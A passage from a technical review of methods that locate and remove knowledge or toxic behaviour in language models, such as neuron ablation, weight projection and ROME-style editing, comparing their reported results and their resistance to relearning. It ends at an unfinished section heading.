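Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, tried to make a model forget phone numbers and other private details. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a 2018 model that predicts missing words, on the Enron emails, a public collection of more than 500,000 company messages. The model memorised some of the phone numbers in the emails.

To score a neuron, they raise its value in 20 small steps from zero to its usual value β, and measure at each step how sensitive the private text's probability *P* is to the neuron:

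*score = (β/20) × sum of the derivatives of log P at β/20, 2β/20, …, β*

The slopes add up to roughly the total rise, so the score is close to log *P* with the neuron working normally minus log *P* with the neuron set to zero. If zeroing a neuron would cut the probability of a phone number from 0.08 to 0.02, its score is about ln 4, or 1.4. When there are several private texts, Wu and colleagues find the highest-scoring neurons for each text and zero the ones that appear for the most texts.

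A phone number's *exposure* measures how well the model remembers it. Exposure is log₂ of the number of possible sequences minus log₂ of the true number's rank in the model's ordering, so losing one point doubles the rank. In 2023, zeroing 200 of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.7 to 9.8. Someone guessing in the model's order would need about 60 times as many guesses. Perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. But a BERT model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.6, so the edited model still remembered a good deal.

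In the control experiment, zeroing 200 randomly chosen neurons lowered exposure from 15.5 to 12.5. That is more than half the reduction from zeroing the neurons chosen by score, which weakens the case for the scores. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One group of phone numbers always followed the words "Contact me at" in the training emails, and with that prompt exposure fell from 12.5 to 9.8. With "You can call me at", it fell only from 13.0 to 12.8. Wu and colleagues count this as robustness because exposure fell for every prompt they tried, but the zeroed neurons seem to have had more to do with the familiar phrase than with the phone numbers.

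DEPN also worked poorly on larger sets. For 1,000 phone numbers, zeroing 2,000 neurons lowered exposure only from 8.3 to 8.0 and raised perplexity to 3.81. The results for names are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues report scores of 1.21 before the edit and 1.15 after it, but the metric as they define it cannot exceed 1. They did not test whether fine-tuning brings the private details back.

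### Turning down neurons that detect toxic text

DEPN scores a neuron by its effect on the output. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) instead score each neuron by how well it detects toxic text. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments from Wikipedia through a model and recorded the highest value that each neuron reached on each comment. A neuron's score is its AUROC, the probability that its recorded value is higher for a random toxic comment than for a random harmless one. The score is 0.5 for a neuron whose activation is unrelated to toxicity and 1 for a perfect detector.

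Their method, AurA, multiplies the value of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

*factor = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)*

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 gets a factor of 0.4, so an activation of 3 becomes 1.2. At 0.95 the factor is 0.1, and at 0.5 it is 1, which leaves the neuron unchanged. A developer can build the factors into the weights once and then run the model as usual.

The gradual scaling matters because far more neurons score slightly above 0.5 than a model can lose and still work well. When Suau and colleagues zeroed all of them in MPT-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6 to over 1,000. They also tried zeroing only the top-scoring neurons, choosing the number that worked best for each model. The table gives their 2024 results. For the toxicity score, a classifier rates the model's continuations of a standard set of prompts from 0 to 1.

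| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: zeroing | Toxicity: AurA | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: zeroing | Perplexity: AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA was clearly better on the first two models, but plain zeroing removed more toxicity from Llama-2 and Mistral, with a similar increase in perplexity. Suau and colleagues suggest that the newer models' different MLP design may explain this. On Llama-2, however, zeroing lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions from 53.1 to 48.9 per cent, while AurA lowered it only to 52.9.

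Their control was cleaner than DEPN's. Turning down random neurons in MPT-7B made perplexity worse and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the AUROC scores do pick out neurons that matter for toxic writing. But a neuron that helps the model recognise an insult, rather than write one, would also get a high score and be turned down. The edited models' perplexity on toxic comments rose by a median of 193, so they assigned much lower probability to toxic text even when someone else had written it.

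AurA also could not reduce toxicity for a few prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia comments used as examples did not capture those ideas.

### Removing directions from the weights

A behaviour may be spread over many neurons, so *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) looks for directions in the residual stream instead of individual neurons. Its method, ProFS, takes pairs of toxic and harmless texts and, at each layer to be edited, subtracts the harmless text's activation from the toxic text's.

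Uppaal and colleagues first remove the component of these differences along the average harmless activation, which mostly carries information about common words and punctuation. They then use singular value decomposition to find the few directions *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ that account for most of what is left. In GPT-2, the first two corresponded to swear words and the next two to general topics such as politics, so they kept only the first two.

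The edit applies to *W*, the matrix through which the layer's MLP neurons write to the residual stream:

*W_edited = (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − vₖvₖᵀ) W*

Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and a neuron writes the vector (2, 1). Its component along *v* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). After the edit, no MLP neuron in that layer can write along *v*. The edit is weaker than ablating the direction while the model runs, because attention and the unedited earlier layers can still write along *v*.

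In 2024, Uppaal and colleagues used ProFS to edit GPT-2 medium from layer 11 onwards, with 500 preference pairs. The edit lowered the model's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8 per cent and raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO, with 2,000 pairs, lowered toxicity less, to 36.4 per cent, but raised perplexity only to 29.9. On Mistral-7B, ProFS lowered average accuracy on seven general tasks from 64.2 to 63.6 per cent.

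Removing a slightly different set of directions can ruin the model. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects the average direction, toxicity fell to 9.9 per cent, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and GPT-2 produced nonsense.

ProFS also gives nearly the same result when half the pairs have their toxic and harmless labels swapped, because swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference, which still lies along the same line. Uppaal and colleagues present this as an advantage, since people often disagree about what is toxic. It also means that the method finds whatever most separates the two texts in a pair, whether or not that is toxicity. They used an existing set of pairs in which the harmless texts come from Wikipedia and a language model wrote the toxic ones, so some of the difference could have been between encyclopaedia prose and generated text. The swear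 words among the top tokens suggest that the difference was mainly toxicity.

The main experiments on AurA and ProFS did not test whether toxicity returned after fine-tuning the edited model. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, list both methods and DEPN as attempts to locate and ablate harmful neurons or directions. They write that fine-tuning, jailbreaks and similar attacks easily reverse all existing unlearning techniques, but they cite no relearning test of AurA, ProFS or DEPN.

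### Retraining one layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, locate a whole layer and then retrain part of it. Their method, DINM, needs a single example, made up of a harmful request, an unsafe reply and a safe one. They compare the activations for the two replies at every layer and choose the layer where the distance between them is greatest:

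*chosen layer = the ℓ that maximises ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖*

This measure is crude because it does not correct for the length of activation vectors. They tend to be longer in later layers, so the measure probably favours those layers whether or not they have more to do with harmful replies.

Wang and colleagues then train only the output matrix of that layer's MLP for a few steps. The loss rewards the safe reply and penalises any change in the model's next-token probabilities on an ordinary question. Unlike DEPN and ProFS, which delete what they locate, DINM uses localisation only to choose which weights to train.

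To test it, they built SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines harmful questions from nine categories with 48 jailbreak prompts. The table gives their 2024 results in per cent. The rate of safe replies is an average over four tests in which the question, the jailbreak prompt or both differed from the example used for editing. They ran FT-L, an existing method, as a baseline. The last column gives scores on a test of general knowledge.

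| Model | Method | Safe replies | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| | FT-L | 74.0 | 55.7 |
| | DINM | 86.7 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| | FT-L | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| | DINM | 96.8 | 47.5 |

Surprisingly, one example protects against many different requests. This may be because the model could already refuse and DINM made it do so more often, which would change its behaviour without removing knowledge. DINM also appends a fixed instruction to every request, which may account for part of the effect.

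Wang and colleagues argue that DPO and ordinary fine-tuning only bypass the toxic weights, whereas DINM makes the weights less toxic to some extent. SafeEdit cannot settle this because it tests new questions, new prompts, fluency and general ability, but not what happens after further fine-tuning.

### Comparing importance on the forget and retain sets

A model can lose its tendency to write toxic text without losing much else. Knowledge of a topic is harder to separate, because the neurons that help with dangerous virology may also help with ordinary biology. A score for choosing which neurons to ablate to remove knowledge should therefore take both the forget set and the retain set into account.

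Selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots introduced in *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), is meant to remove a skill. It measures each neuron's importance on both sets from its activations, divides one by the other, and zeroes the neurons for which the ratio is highest:

*score = importance on the forget set / importance on the retain set*

Take three neurons with invented importances:

| Neuron | Forget set | Retain set | Ratio |
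|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |

Neuron A is an ideal target because it matters a great deal to the unwanted skill and little to anything else. Neuron C ranks second, although zeroing it would achieve almost nothing because it hardly matters to either set. Neuron B matters most to the forget set but has the lowest ratio, so it stays. Keeping B protects the model's utility, but it may also preserve part of the skill, since B accounts for more than half of the three neurons' total importance on the forget set.

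Sparing B is defensible, but ranking C so highly is hard to justify. A fourth neuron with a forget importance of 0.6 and a retain importance of 0.15 would have a ratio of 4 and rank below C, although it matters twelve times as much to the forget set. Ratios with small denominators are also unreliable. If a slightly different sample of retain texts raised C's retain importance from 0.01 to 0.02, its ratio would drop from 5 to 2.5.

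Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested selective pruning on newer models. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3 to 51.5 per cent and on MMLU from 78.8 to 76.4 per cent. RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy further, to 47.9 per cent, but reduced MMLU only to 78.2 per cent. On TOFU, pruning left Llama-3.2-1B with an average utility of 0.49, compared with 0.60 for a model trained only on the retained authors. Chen and colleagues note that the original study of selective pruning did not test relearning. Their variant, Forget-Retain Pruning, scores individual weights and favours larger ones, which makes it less likely to choose weights that hardly matter.

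*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) also compares importances, but for individual weights, and it shrinks the weights instead of zeroing them. It measures a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which is the average over the data of the squared derivative, with respect to that weight, of the log-probability the model gives to the correct output. This value is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions.

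Write *F* for a weight's importance on the forget set and *D* for its importance on all the training data. The method, SSD for short, leaves the weight alone unless *F* is more than α times *D*. Otherwise it multiplies the weight by

*factor = λ × D/F, or 1 if that is smaller*

With α at 10 and λ at 1, a weight with *F* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.03 has a ratio of 20, so it passes the threshold and shrinks to a twentieth of its size. A weight with *F* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.3 has a ratio of only 2 and stays unchanged. As in AurA, the strength of the intervention depends on the score, so a weight that barely passes the threshold shrinks less than one that passes it easily.

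In 2023, SSD worked very well on image classifiers. In one test with 20 classes of images, it reduced accuracy on the class to be forgotten from 82.3 to 1.8 per cent, while accuracy on the others went from 82.6 to 83.2 per cent. For another class, accuracy fell from 91.1 per cent to zero, again with no loss on the others. In both cases, a classifier retrained without the class scored zero on it. But a class of images is probably much easier to separate than a fact in a language model, because the class has its own label and its images look alike.

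### Choosing which weights to train

The score can also decide which weights an ordinary unlearning method may change, with all the others frozen. Gradients make such scores cheap to compute. For a small enough change, setting a weight *w* to zero changes a loss *L* by about

*−w × ∂L/∂w*

If a weight *w* is 0.5 and the derivative of the forget-set loss with respect to *w* is −2, zeroing *w* would raise that loss by about 1. One pass through the data gives this estimate for every weight, whereas zeroing the weights one at a time would take billions of passes. The estimate is less reliable for large weights, and it ignores interactions between weights. If two weights do the same job, either one may look unimportant because zeroing it leaves the other in place.

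*WAGLE* (2024) selects weights by this kind of gradient attribution, then applies GradDiff, NPO or training on refusals to those weights only. On TOFU, it compares this selection with training the whole model, training LoRA adapters, and training similarly sparse subsets chosen at random, by weight size, or by Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies a weight's size by the strength of its input. The random subset is the most informative control because training fewer weights limits the damage to a model whichever weights are chosen, so a good utility score does not by itself show that the method selected the right weights.

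MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (2024), selects whole modules of the model instead of individual weights. It targets private and copyrighted material, where a common failure is *over-forgetting*. For example, unlearning someone's private details may also remove public facts about the same person. The paper's benchmark, KnowUnDo, tests for this by separating what the model should forget from closely related knowledge it should keep. But a module contains millions of weights, and most of them presumably serve both kinds of knowledge. The paper suggests localising down to individual neurons to make the unlearning more precise.

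### Rewriting facts

The most precise interventions come from knowledge editing, which aims to replace one fact with another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts. Boglioni and colleagues class ROME and its successors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, as methods that first locate knowledge and then remove it. These methods can be used to unlearn a fact by replacing the correct answer with a refusal or an admission of ignorance.

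ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k* is the list of how strongly each neuron in the layer fires, and the value *Wk* is the vector that the layer writes to the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of "Emmanuel Macron is the President of". The key *k*\* represents the subject alone, Emmanuel Macron. The value that comes back carries facts about him, including the one that leads the model to complete the sentence with "France". ROME first finds a value *v*\* that would make it say "England", then adds to *W* the matrix

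*Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)*

where *C* summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. This is the change that satisfies (*W* + Δ)*k*\* = *v*\* exactly while disturbing the usual keys as little as possible.

Suppose there are only two neurons, *C* is the identity matrix, *k*\* is (1, 0), and the edit changes the value for *k*\* from (2, 1) to (0, 3). For any key, the edit then adds (−2, 2) times the key's first number to its value. A key of (0, 1) keeps its value, but the edit also unintentionally adds 0.6 × (−2, 2) = (−1.2, 1.2) to the value of a related fact with the key (0.6, 0.8).

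ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the edits over several layers and scales to about 100 times as many facts as earlier methods. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, it also drops ROME's demand that every new value be exactly right, and minimises the total squared error on old and new facts together. With the new keys as the columns of *K* and their target values as the columns of *M*, the change at one layer, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) sets it out, is

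*Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹*

In the two-neuron example, this halves the edit. The value for *k*\* moves from (2, 1) to (1, 2), which is halfway to the target, and the unwanted change to the related fact is also half as large. A developer removing hazardous facts would want a stronger edit, but that disturbs more of what the model should keep.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this trade-off by editing one fact after another in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Every ROME edit succeeded until the model suddenly collapsed, sometimes because of a single edit. MEMIT was more stable than ROME and lost about a third as many earlier edits, but some of its edits failed. With both methods, the model became steadily less accurate on unedited facts as the edits accumulated. Removing hazardous knowledge of biology would require a great many edits.

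*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent this by restricting the edit to the null space of the keys to be kept, which means the changes that have no effect on those keys. If their matrix is *K*₀, the edit has to satisfy

*ΔK₀ = 0*

In the example, one can protect the related fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) by making the change (−2.5, 2.5) times (0.8*k*₁ − 0.6*k*₂), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two numbers of the key. This change is zero for (0.6, 0.8) and (−2, 2) for (1, 0), as required. Protecting the related fact requires a larger change to the weights, and the required change grows as the protected key gets closer to the edited one. If the two keys pointed the same way, no such edit would exist. A dangerous fact is therefore harder to remove by this method the more it has in common with harmless ones.

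All three methods attach the new fact to the subject as the prompt names it. ROME needs one edit for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and another for the same statement starting from the Space Needle, and MEMIT has the same limitation. Sondej and Yang cite a 2022 finding that removing facts about "cheese" with ROME did not affect the same facts about "fromage". This is tolerable when correcting an outdated fact, since most users will ask in the expected way. But when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, any synonym, language or reversed wording that the editor overlooked can still elicit the fact. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which such edits were very effective for unlearning, but they also name relearning as a weakness of the whole approach.

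## Do these methods find the place where the knowledge is stored?

Every method that ablates or edits located weights depends on a score, which researchers usually can't verify because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. If a second score agrees with the first, this shows only that both respond to the same things, and both could be wrong in the same way. Boglioni and colleagues call checking one score against another circular.

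Another check is to edit the located part and see whether the model's answers change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues objected in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a successful edit doesn't show that the located part was the best one to edit, or that editing another part couldn't have made the same change. With DEPN, for example, zeroing random neurons had more than half the effect of zeroing the located ones.

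Researchers can test a localisation method by choosing some weights in advance and training new facts into those weights only. They then know which weights store the facts and can check whether the method finds them. But the planted facts may not resemble those a model learns in ordinary training, which limits what such experiments can show.

### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. The researcher takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. In one example from Hase and colleagues, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. She then runs the noisy prompt again, but copies activations from the clean run into a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations must have carried the fact:

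*tracing effect = (probability after copying − noisy probability) / (clean probability − noisy probability)*

If copying brought the probability of "Seattle" up to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the layers with the strongest effects are also the best ones to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one, at nine layers. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.9 scores 0.89/0.99, or 0.90.

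At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

Some of this is a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same in other tasks, including erasure, where the aim is only to make the right answer less likely. In these tasks the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much of it unexplained, yet the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2 points.

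They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes, which would suppress the fact rather than remove it. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models of up to six billion parameters.

### Neurons that several texts share

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two tests for localisation methods. The INJ test trains new information into a small set of weights and checks whether a method identifies those weights. The DEL test uses a text that the model memorised in pretraining. It switches off the neurons that a method has located and measures how much of the text the model can no longer reproduce.

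According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), integrated gradients (the kind of score DEPN uses) and two pruning-based methods located the data well. But in the DEL test, every method had trouble erasing the chosen text without also erasing other memorised texts. The located neurons helped the model recall both the chosen text and others.

The answer may depend partly on what researchers asked the model to forget. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites 2024 work which found that no single point in a model holds a memorised paragraph. Certain words in the opening trigger later words, and the model fills in the rest using its general command of language. Ablating all of that would damage the model's ability to write. A single fact is smaller and could be stored more compactly. The same paper also cites a 2025 finding that switching off attention blocks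 in the highest layers reduced verbatim recall while preserving performance. That is encouraging, although reducing verbatim recall in general is easier than removing one particular text.

### Unlearning in the right weights and in the wrong ones

Chang and colleagues did not use their planted data to test unlearning, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did run a test with planted data in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They first compared existing localisation methods with chance, using TOFU with 10 per cent of its questions as the forget set. Each method scored the MLP neurons, and NPO then trained only the output weights of the top 10 per cent. As a control, they trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

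A single result can mislead here, because a method that forgets more usually also damages more. Lee and colleagues therefore tracked forgetting and retention throughout the training and took the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better:

| How the neurons were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| By their activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
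| By MemFlex's score | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| By WAGLE's score | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best on both models. Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the methods to score neurons, because MemFlex normally selects modules and WAGLE selects individual weights, so the original methods might do somewhat better. Even so, this result doesn't seem to support the scores.

The scores might simply have pointed to the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues set up an experiment in which they knew the right ones:

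1. They fine-tuned a model on TOFU's retain set, using all its weights.
2. They picked 10 per cent of the neurons at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only the output weights of those neurons.
3. They made the model unlearn the forget set twice, once by training those same neurons and once by training a different 10 per cent.

Knowing the right neurons made almost no difference. With NPO on Llama, the area was 0.619 for the right neurons and 0.625 for the wrong ones, and with RMU it was 0.502 and 0.506. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. Each comparison used five random seeds, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage but would probably have detected a large one.

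Lee and colleagues then trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. The wrong neurons could reproduce these outputs about as well as the right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of weights.

This conclusion depends on what counts as effective. Suppose two neurons fire on a question and write (0, 3) and (1, 0) to the residual stream, and the first carries the fact. Training could change the first output to (0, 0), or leave it alone and change the second to (1, −3). The sum is (1, 0) either way, so the model gives the same answer. But in the second case, the weights that hold the fact have not changed, and any later training that moves the −3 toward 0 will bring the fact back.

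When Lee and colleagues trained the wrong neurons, the output weights where they had put the forget set did not change. Their measures depend on the model's answers, and they did not test relearning. The experiment shows that changing weights almost anywhere in a model can suppress a fact, but a recovery test is needed to tell whether removing the fact requires changing the weights that hold it. They also left out training on the retain set, which most unlearning methods include, and they acknowledge that facts trained into a fixed set of neurons may behave differently from facts learned with all the weights.

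### LACUNA

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, combines planted facts with a recovery test. They continued pretraining two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5 per cent of the weights, scattered at random through nearly the whole model. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The models' scores on general tests barely changed.

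Three of the groups supply the forget set and three the retain set. The details to forget are email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, with 100 people to forget and 100 to keep for each kind. Boglioni and colleagues used only people whose details the model had memorised. They also made the task easier by always putting different kinds of detail in the two sets, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to keep, because some methods did poorly when both sets held the same kind. Someone who asks a company to erase their email address would need the harder version, in which the model forgets one person's address and keeps other people's.

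To measure precision, they score every weight by how much unlearning changed it, then compute the AUC, which AurA also uses to score neurons. Here the AUC is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' 15 per cent scores higher than a random weight from outside it, and 0.5 is again chance. They tried several kinds of score, including one for whether unlearning reversed the changes made by the planting, and reported each method's highest AUC.

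They tested SimNPO, which trains all the weights, along with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which edit or train only chosen parts of the model. For comparison, they added an oracle that runs GradDiff but can change only the weights that hold the forget set. The table gives the results for email addresses. The forgetting columns show the percentage of tokens the model still got right in the answers it was meant to forget.

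| Method | AUC, 1B | AUC, 7B | Still right, 1B | Still right, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

The other three kinds of detail gave almost identical AUCs. SimNPO's AUC never exceeded 0.516, and MemFlex's never exceeded 0.501. The oracle's high AUC is expected, since it was given the answer from the start. Its AUC is presumably below 1 because training left some of the permitted weights unchanged.

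The 7B model's answers showed as much forgetting of the email addresses with MemFlex as with the oracle, although MemFlex's precision was no better than chance. SimNPO had good forgetting scores on both models, but it lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail. The oracle never lowered the score by more than 1.5 points.

The scattered weights make this a hard test for AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Every module that could hold planted details contains about the same share of the forget groups' weights, so MemFlex's choice of modules can't raise the AUC. AlphaEdit changes a matrix by adding products of vectors, which can hardly single out individual entries scattered at random. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the parts that each method can edit and found no improvement. They took the choice of AlphaEdit's layers from earlier work rather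 than running causal tracing themselves. The result shows that these methods do not find planted facts at the level of single weights, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would find the right layer or module in a model where the facts cluster.

### Does precision prevent leaks?

To test recovery, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's personal details, which the model had memorised but which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. This data contained none of the forgotten details. They then asked the model for the forgotten details up to 200 times per person and counted how many of the 100 people's details it produced at least once.

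After the fine-tuning, the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked a large part of the forget set for email addresses. The SimNPO model leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. The 7B MemFlex model is the most telling case, because its answers had looked as clean as the oracle's before the fine-tuning. Boglioni and colleagues take these results as encouraging evidence that precision is associated with real erasure.

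They also report results that fit less well. For phone numbers and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the fine-tuning as well as the oracle did, although its precision was close to chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model, which they call an isolated exception and do not explain. The 7B model generally leaked less than the 1B model, and they do not know whether larger models are harder to reverse or whether their test was too weak for the 7B model. When SimNPO and the oracle did leak, they often leaked the same people's details, and for licence numbers the two sets of people were identical. Some details may therefore be hard to remove with any method.

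The comparison also lacks a control like Lee and colleagues'. The oracle differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it may change, so part of its advantage could come from the objective. Running GradDiff on the wrong 15 per cent of the weights, then applying the same recovery test, would separate the two effects.

The oracle also had an advantage that a real method might never have. LACUNA stores information about the people to forget and the people to keep in separate weights, so editing only the weights for the people to forget doesn't change the weights for the people to keep. Lee and colleagues had trained every weight on the retain set, including those they later trained on the forget set. This difference is probably one reason why knowing the right place helped so much in LACUNA and not at all in their experiment. The other reason is that they looked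 only at the model's answers.

### Where a model looks a fact up and where it reads it out

Researchers may also have been locating the wrong stage of recall. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages. In the first, called fact lookup, the model reads an athlete's name and MLPs in fairly early layers add information about that person, including the sport, to the residual stream. In the second, called attribute extraction, later attention heads and MLPs pick out the sport and turn it into the next word.

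Methods such as causal tracing score a component by its effect on the output. Guo and colleagues argue that this favours the components that extract a fact, which affect the output directly, over those that look it up, whose effect is more diffuse. Editing the extraction components would stop the model from giving the answer in the usual format, but the fact (an athlete's sport, for example) would still be in the residual stream, where other components could use it.

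To find the lookup stage, they trained linear probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy climbed steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For more varied facts, where such probes don't work, they first found the components that write the answer and then the MLPs that supply information to those components.

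One 2024 experiment made models forget the sport of every basketball player in its data by training only the chosen components. The table shows how often, in percent, the models still gave the right sport, first when completing a sentence like those used in training and then when answering a multiple-choice question with four sports.

| Components trained | Sentence | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
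| Attribution patching (a fast approximation of causal tracing) | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

With attribution patching, the model never completed the sentence correctly but still answered most questions correctly in the other format. Training the lookup MLPs removed the correct answers in both formats, but the resulting 11 per cent accuracy is well below the 25 per cent that guessing would give. The forget set contained every basketball player, so the model may have learned to avoid the word "basketball" without losing any knowledge.

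A second experiment avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports in the data and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half, as in Deeb and Roger's held-out test. The models recovered as much as 63 per cent of the forgotten information when the researchers had edited components chosen by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent when they had edited the lookup MLPs. In models edited by output-based methods, probes could still identify the original sport from the early layers, with almost perfect accuracy at the best layer. The probes were much less accurate on models whose lookup MLPs had changed.

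These numbers compare lookup with output-based localisation, which turned out to be a weak baseline. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe four simpler choices as competitive in the relearning test: training the whole model, all the MLPs, random components or random MLPs. Lookup still did best, but by a smaller margin. On the more varied facts, no model regained more than 7 per cent accuracy, so that test could not separate the methods. These results are good evidence that effects on the output are a bad guide to where knowledge is stored, in line with Hase and colleagues' earlier findings. The evidence that lookup layers are a good guide is weaker, and much of it comes from one narrow kind of fact.

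### When topics share structure

Even with perfect localisation, unlearning would do damage if the model also used the weights that hold dangerous knowledge for other things. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (September 2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying how much two topics overlap inside a model. They trained six small models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. During training they used SGTM, a method that steers one topic, in this case biology, into chosen weights. They applied it for a different share of the training steps in each model, from none to all. The larger the share, the easier it was to tell a model's activations on biology articles from those on other articles.

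They then ran three unlearning methods on every model without giving the methods any information about the training. They compared how much the loss on retained text had risen once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. For gradient ascent with weighted tokens and for RMU, the rise was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. For the third method, which pushes the weights as far as possible from their starting values while training on the retain set, the rise was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

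The harder case is knowledge close to the forget set, such as medicine and chemistry, which was not in the data the unlearning methods used to mark what to keep. Gradient ascent again did about four times less damage in the separated models. RMU showed no clear pattern, possibly because it did so little damage in every model that differences were hard to measure.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that SGTM may change other properties of a model besides the overlap. It surely changes location, since it works by pushing biology knowledge into a few attention heads and neurons, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of overlap from the effect of concentration. They also did not test relearning. They do show that the same unlearning method, with the same data, can do four times as much collateral damage in one model as in another because the models organise knowledge differently, and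 a better localisation method would not change that organisation.

### Poor localisation or scattered knowledge?

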